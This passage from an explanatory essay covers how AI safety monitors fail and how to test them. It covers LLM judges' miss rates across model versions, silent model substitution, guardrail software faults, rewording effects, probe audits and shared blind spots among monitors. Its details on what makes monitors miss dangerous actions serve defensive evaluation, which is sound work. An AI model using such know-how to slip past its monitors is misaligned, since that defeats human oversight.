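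AI monitors and engineered safety systems also both change after their makers have approved them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as running a command, before it acts. Of the 560 actions that a monitor should have blocked, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the monitor, missed 38 in one round and 21 in another. Its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95. A developer who switched to Sonnet 5 without retesting the monitor could have ended up with about 2.5 to 4.5 times as many misses.

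The same model, Sonnet 4.6, raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in the first round and on 76 in the second. The two rounds presented the actions under different conditions, and the records of the first are too sparse to show which difference caused the increase.

A monitor can also change without its owner's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name in a field of the response.

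### Where they differ

The strongest objection to the comparison is that text is a text monitor's intended input. At Haddam Neck, tape over the chip's window kept out light without affecting the smoke detectors. A text's style can't be blocked separately from its meaning, because the same words carry both. Machine learning researchers use the term "spurious feature" for a pattern that accompanied the right answer in training but wasn't a reason for it. That term describes a judge's susceptibility to stories better than "unintended channel" does. The closest engineering case is the satellite that apparently registered sunlight as rocket exhaust, since it also received the kind of signal it was built to detect.

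Some inputs to AI monitors do fit the original term. Rounding that depends on other users' messages and a permission addressed to another model are both unrelated to the text under review. Developers can stop them from affecting the monitor without changing what it has learned.

Software is also much easier to experiment on than a fire panel. A developer can save the text that caused a false alarm, run it a thousand times overnight and remove one word at a time. Repair is harder, though. In ordinary software, a developer can usually trace a failed test to a faulty line of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters, which nobody can correct one by one.

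Many of the measured effects are also small. In Zhou and colleagues' study, changes of tone reversed only about 2% of the most sensitive judges' correct verdicts. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous messages the monitor sees. If it sees 10,000 a month, a rise of 2 percentage points in its miss rate means 200 more misses a month.

### Ordinary requests that bypass a monitor

The closest published equivalent to the fire panel and airbag accidents is a set of 18 software faults that Liao (2026) reproduced in *Monitor-Validity Failures*. The faults came from the public repair records of 11 projects that build AI applications or their safeguards. In each case the application kept working, but evidence of danger did not reach the part of the software that needed it.

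One fault was in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. Its detector reported the forbidden text, but the code that should have turned this result into a decision to block was missing. In another kind of fault, a monitor reads the "messages" field of a request, while a newer request format puts the text in the "input" field. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected a protective action, such as blocking a reply or pausing for a person's approval.

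Several of these are unintended channels in the strict sense, because an ordinary choice of format disconnects a working detector. However, Liao tested them with planted text and does not show that anything harmful got through in real use, and the experiments on judges and probes don't document such an incident either. ChatGPT's blocked names are a well-documented case from a public service, but they were false alarms. None of these is an established case of an incidental input disabling a working AI monitor and leading to harm. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a monitor that misses something usually leaves no record of the miss.

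### Changing what should not matter

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the right verdict, only that both versions should get the same one. An immunity test works on the same principle. *MTTM* (2023) applied the method to commercial moderation software and found many errors, although its changes to the inputs imitated deliberate evasion.

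A test of an LLM judge could go as follows.

1. Collect texts that include both dangerous and harmless examples.
2. Run each text through the judge twice, unchanged, and count how often the verdicts differ.
3. Change one thing that should not matter, such as the layout, and have people confirm that the meaning is the same.
4. Run the changed texts, count how often the verdicts differ from the originals, and subtract the count from step 2.
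5. Make a change that should matter, and check that the verdicts move in the right direction.

Suppose that 12 of 1,000 verdicts differ between identical runs and 40 differ after the layout changes. The excess is 28, or 2.8%. The margin of error is roughly

2 × √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.012 × 0.988/1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

so the layout probably affects between 1.4% and 4.2% of verdicts. The developer should then count the changes in each direction, because 28 new misses are a different problem from 28 new false alarms. Step 5 is necessary because a broken judge that calls everything safe would pass the first four steps perfectly.

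*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether four small commercial models, used as safety judges, change their verdicts when the safety policy is reworded. The records of agents' behaviour stayed the same, and three annotators checked that each rewording meant the same as the original policy. Rewording the policy changed verdicts more often than rerunning the judge with the original wording, by up to 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four models, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive change.

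When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from "unsafe" to "safe", so the verdicts did depend on the policy's content. The smallest effect of a real change was over three times the largest excess from rewording, so Weng and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no excess, so the problem may shrink as judges improve.

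Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded chatbots' replies instead. One monitor gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Across six monitors, rewording changed the verdict on fewer than 1% of the replies a monitor had confidently rated safe, but on between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe.

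The higher figures are probably less bad than they look. A reply counted as changed if any one of its rewordings received a different verdict. If each rewording has a 5% chance of changing the verdict and a reply has ten rewordings, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Several of the percentages are round numbers (50, 60 and 75), which suggests that this group contained few replies. A small language model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some may have changed the reply's meaning.

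Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the monitors to give all versions of a reply similar scores. For the larger version of LLaMA Guard 3, this reduced the average rate of changed verdicts from 45% to 25% and slightly improved accuracy on a standard test. But the improvement only partly carried over to styles left out of the retraining, such as legal language and pirate talk. After retraining, rewording a reply in those styles changed the verdict on 10.0% of the replies the monitor had confidently called safe, up from 6.5%.

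Metamorphic tests can also miss kinds of input that nobody thought to try, a problem that immunity tests largely avoid. A laboratory can step through all the radio frequencies between two limits, but wording doesn't lie on a scale like that, so a monitor that passes with bullet points and news reports may still fail with poems. A covering array doesn't help with this, because it includes only the styles that someone has listed.

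### A test button for a monitor

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked the work of an AI agent in everyday use once a day. It raised no alarms in 12 days, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was undefined (zero divided by zero). The lack of alarms was good evidence that the monitor did not flood its users with false ones, but it could not show whether the monitor would detect a real failure.

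A smoke alarm's test button solves part of this problem. A developer can do the same for an AI monitor by planting a case it should catch and checking that it does. If the developer had planted five cases a day for those 12 days and the monitor had caught all 60, the rule of three would put its miss rate for cases of that kind below about 5%.

The location of the planted case matters as much as its content. Liao uses a harmless marker, such as a made-up password, and places it only in the part of the request that has changed. If the marker is in every part, the monitor may find it in an old part, and the test will pass even if the monitor can't read the new one. The test then checks separately whether the monitor received the marker and whether the software acted on the result. With NeMo Guardrails, a test of the detector alone would have passed, because the fault came after the detector.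 In the five cases where Liao compared methods, ordinary tests of the application also passed despite the fault.

A planted test case mainly checks whether the parts of the monitoring system are connected. A monitor that always catches the same made-up password may still miss a danger nobody has thought of, just as the test button on a smoke alarm can sound the horn without showing whether smoke can reach the sensor.

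### Incident records

Liao could find the 18 faults because developers had repaired them in public. Those repair records served much the same purpose as the NRC's notices about Halon systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of graders that were accidentally shown a model's reasoning are similarly useful because they give other developers a specific error to look for.

A useful report on an AI monitor would include the exact input text, the monitor's instructions, its threshold and the version of the model that responded. Yang recommends recording the version on every call, since the model that responds may not be the one named in the request. Without this record, an engineer might spend days trying to reproduce a fault in the wrong model.

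Sharing such reports carries risks that the camera-flash notice did not. The text may be someone's private conversation, and a precise description of what silences a monitor could help people do it deliberately. Developers could avoid some of these risks by publishing the type of change and the size of its effect without the text itself.

### An audit of probes as alarms

A probe that ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones may still make a poor alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited activation probes on four tasks to see which of three claims the evidence supported:

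- that the activations contain relevant information,
- that they improve on a monitor that uses only the visible text,
- that an alarm with a fixed threshold catches enough and keeps its false alarms within a set limit.

The probes predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse, whether an agent would follow instructions hidden in a tool's output, and whether an agent would fail a task on a website. Gao used one set of harmless cases to choose thresholds that should, with 95% confidence, keep the false-positive rate below 5% or 10%, and then tested those thresholds on other cases.

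| Task | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit (%) | False alarms, 5% limit (%) | Caught, 10% limit (%) | False alarms, 10% limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.94 | 50 | 1.0 | 65 | 2.0 |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 72 | 1.8 | 78 | 8.7 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 53 | 18.7 |
| Website tasks | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

All four tasks supported the first claim. The second held for high-stakes requests and refusals, where adding the probe to a text-based score caught more cases than the score alone. The third failed on all four tasks. Even with the text-based score added, neither of the two better tasks reached 80% detection at both limits, the minimum Gao had set.

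On hidden instructions, the probe caught 2 of 38 dangerous cases at the 5% limit. A second version caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. At the 10% limit, the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the ones Gao used to set the threshold, this many false alarms would have occurred less than one time in 500. The test cases evidently differed from those, so the threshold no longer suited them, much as an immunity certificate for a metal ship doesn't apply to a plastic one.

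The website probe had too few harmless examples to set any threshold. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 independent harmless cases with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and Gao had only 23. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in 23 cases about 31% of the time. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, so that a monitor that never raised an alarm would not be credited with avoiding false ones.

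The audit also shows why developers need to decide what counts as one alarm. In the hidden-instruction tests, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the monitor. If the attempts were independent, a probe with a 5% false-positive rate per attempt would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks. Reporting only the 5% rate would greatly understate how often people had to deal with an alarm.

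These results don't show that probes fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim that they do. The tasks were not a random sample, and earlier results for two of them were known when the audit began. The test on hidden instructions had two fewer dangerous cases than Gao had specified in advance. The 80% minimum is also a choice, and a first filter that falls well below it could still be useful.

### Several monitors with the same blind spot

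A developer might accept that each monitor has weaknesses but expect that when one fails, another will work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic behind this hope. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time is not very reliable, but five independent ones would all fail only 0.01⁵ of the time, or once in ten billion.

That figure depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose each monitor misses a share *p* of dangerous cases, and a fraction β of those misses come from a cause that affects every monitor. The share that all *n* monitors miss is then

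β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of the cases they should catch would together miss 1%. If 30% of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, the pair misses 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. Adding more monitors with the same weakness reduces only the second term, so ten would still miss about 3%.

Yang measured how often this happens on the 560 actions that monitors should have blocked. The monitors were LLM judges and a list of 174 rules that search an action for dangerous text patterns. If two monitors missed actions independently, the share missed by both would be the product of their individual miss rates.

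| Pair | Both miss if independent (%) | Both missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, so by the formula above, about 46% of their misses shared a cause. Yang also expresses the result as an equivalent number of independent monitors. For two monitors with the same miss rate, this number is ln *J*/ln *p*, where *p* is the miss rate of each and *J* is the share that both miss. For Haiku and Opus, it is about 1.3, so the second judge added much less than an independent one would have.

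Sonnet caught only three of the 29 actions that both Haiku and Opus missed. With a miss rate of 17%, it would have caught about 24 if its misses had been independent of theirs. The rule list caught 22 of the 26 actions that all three judges missed.

Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In Yang's tests, a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth about 1.3 or 1.4 independent monitors, depending on how one counts the actions that a judge refers to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if someone reviews those referrals and 9.8% if nobody does.

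Two judges can miss the same actions without sharing a flaw. Suppose 21% of the dangerous actions are so hard to recognise that each judge misses half of them at random, and both judges catch all the others. Each judge then misses 10.5%, and both miss 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.3%, almost exactly what Haiku and Opus did. Yang estimates that differences in difficulty explain between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on the measure of difficulty.

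Language models also make similar mistakes outside monitoring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. These studies measure which wrong answer models choose, so they don't directly show how often two monitors would miss the same danger.

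Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors. If the same is true of monitors, upgrading both in a pair may help less than expected. Suppose better models halve each monitor's miss rate from 10% to 5%, but the shared fraction doubles from 30% to 60%. The pair's miss rate then falls only from about 3.5% to 3.0%.

Combining different kinds of monitor looks more promising, as it does with radar and infrared, but Yang's results don't establish that the rules and judges are independent. On a set of risky commands from another team, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped considerably more. Adding a different kind of monitor also helps only if it catches enough dangerous actions, and the rule list missed 53% of those in a separate group involving cloud services and similar systems.

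A monitor's miss rate is a poor measure of how much it adds to other monitors. When Yang extended the list with rules for cloud services, the list's miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but it caught no more of the actions that any three of the judges had missed. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore test it on the cases that the first one misses.
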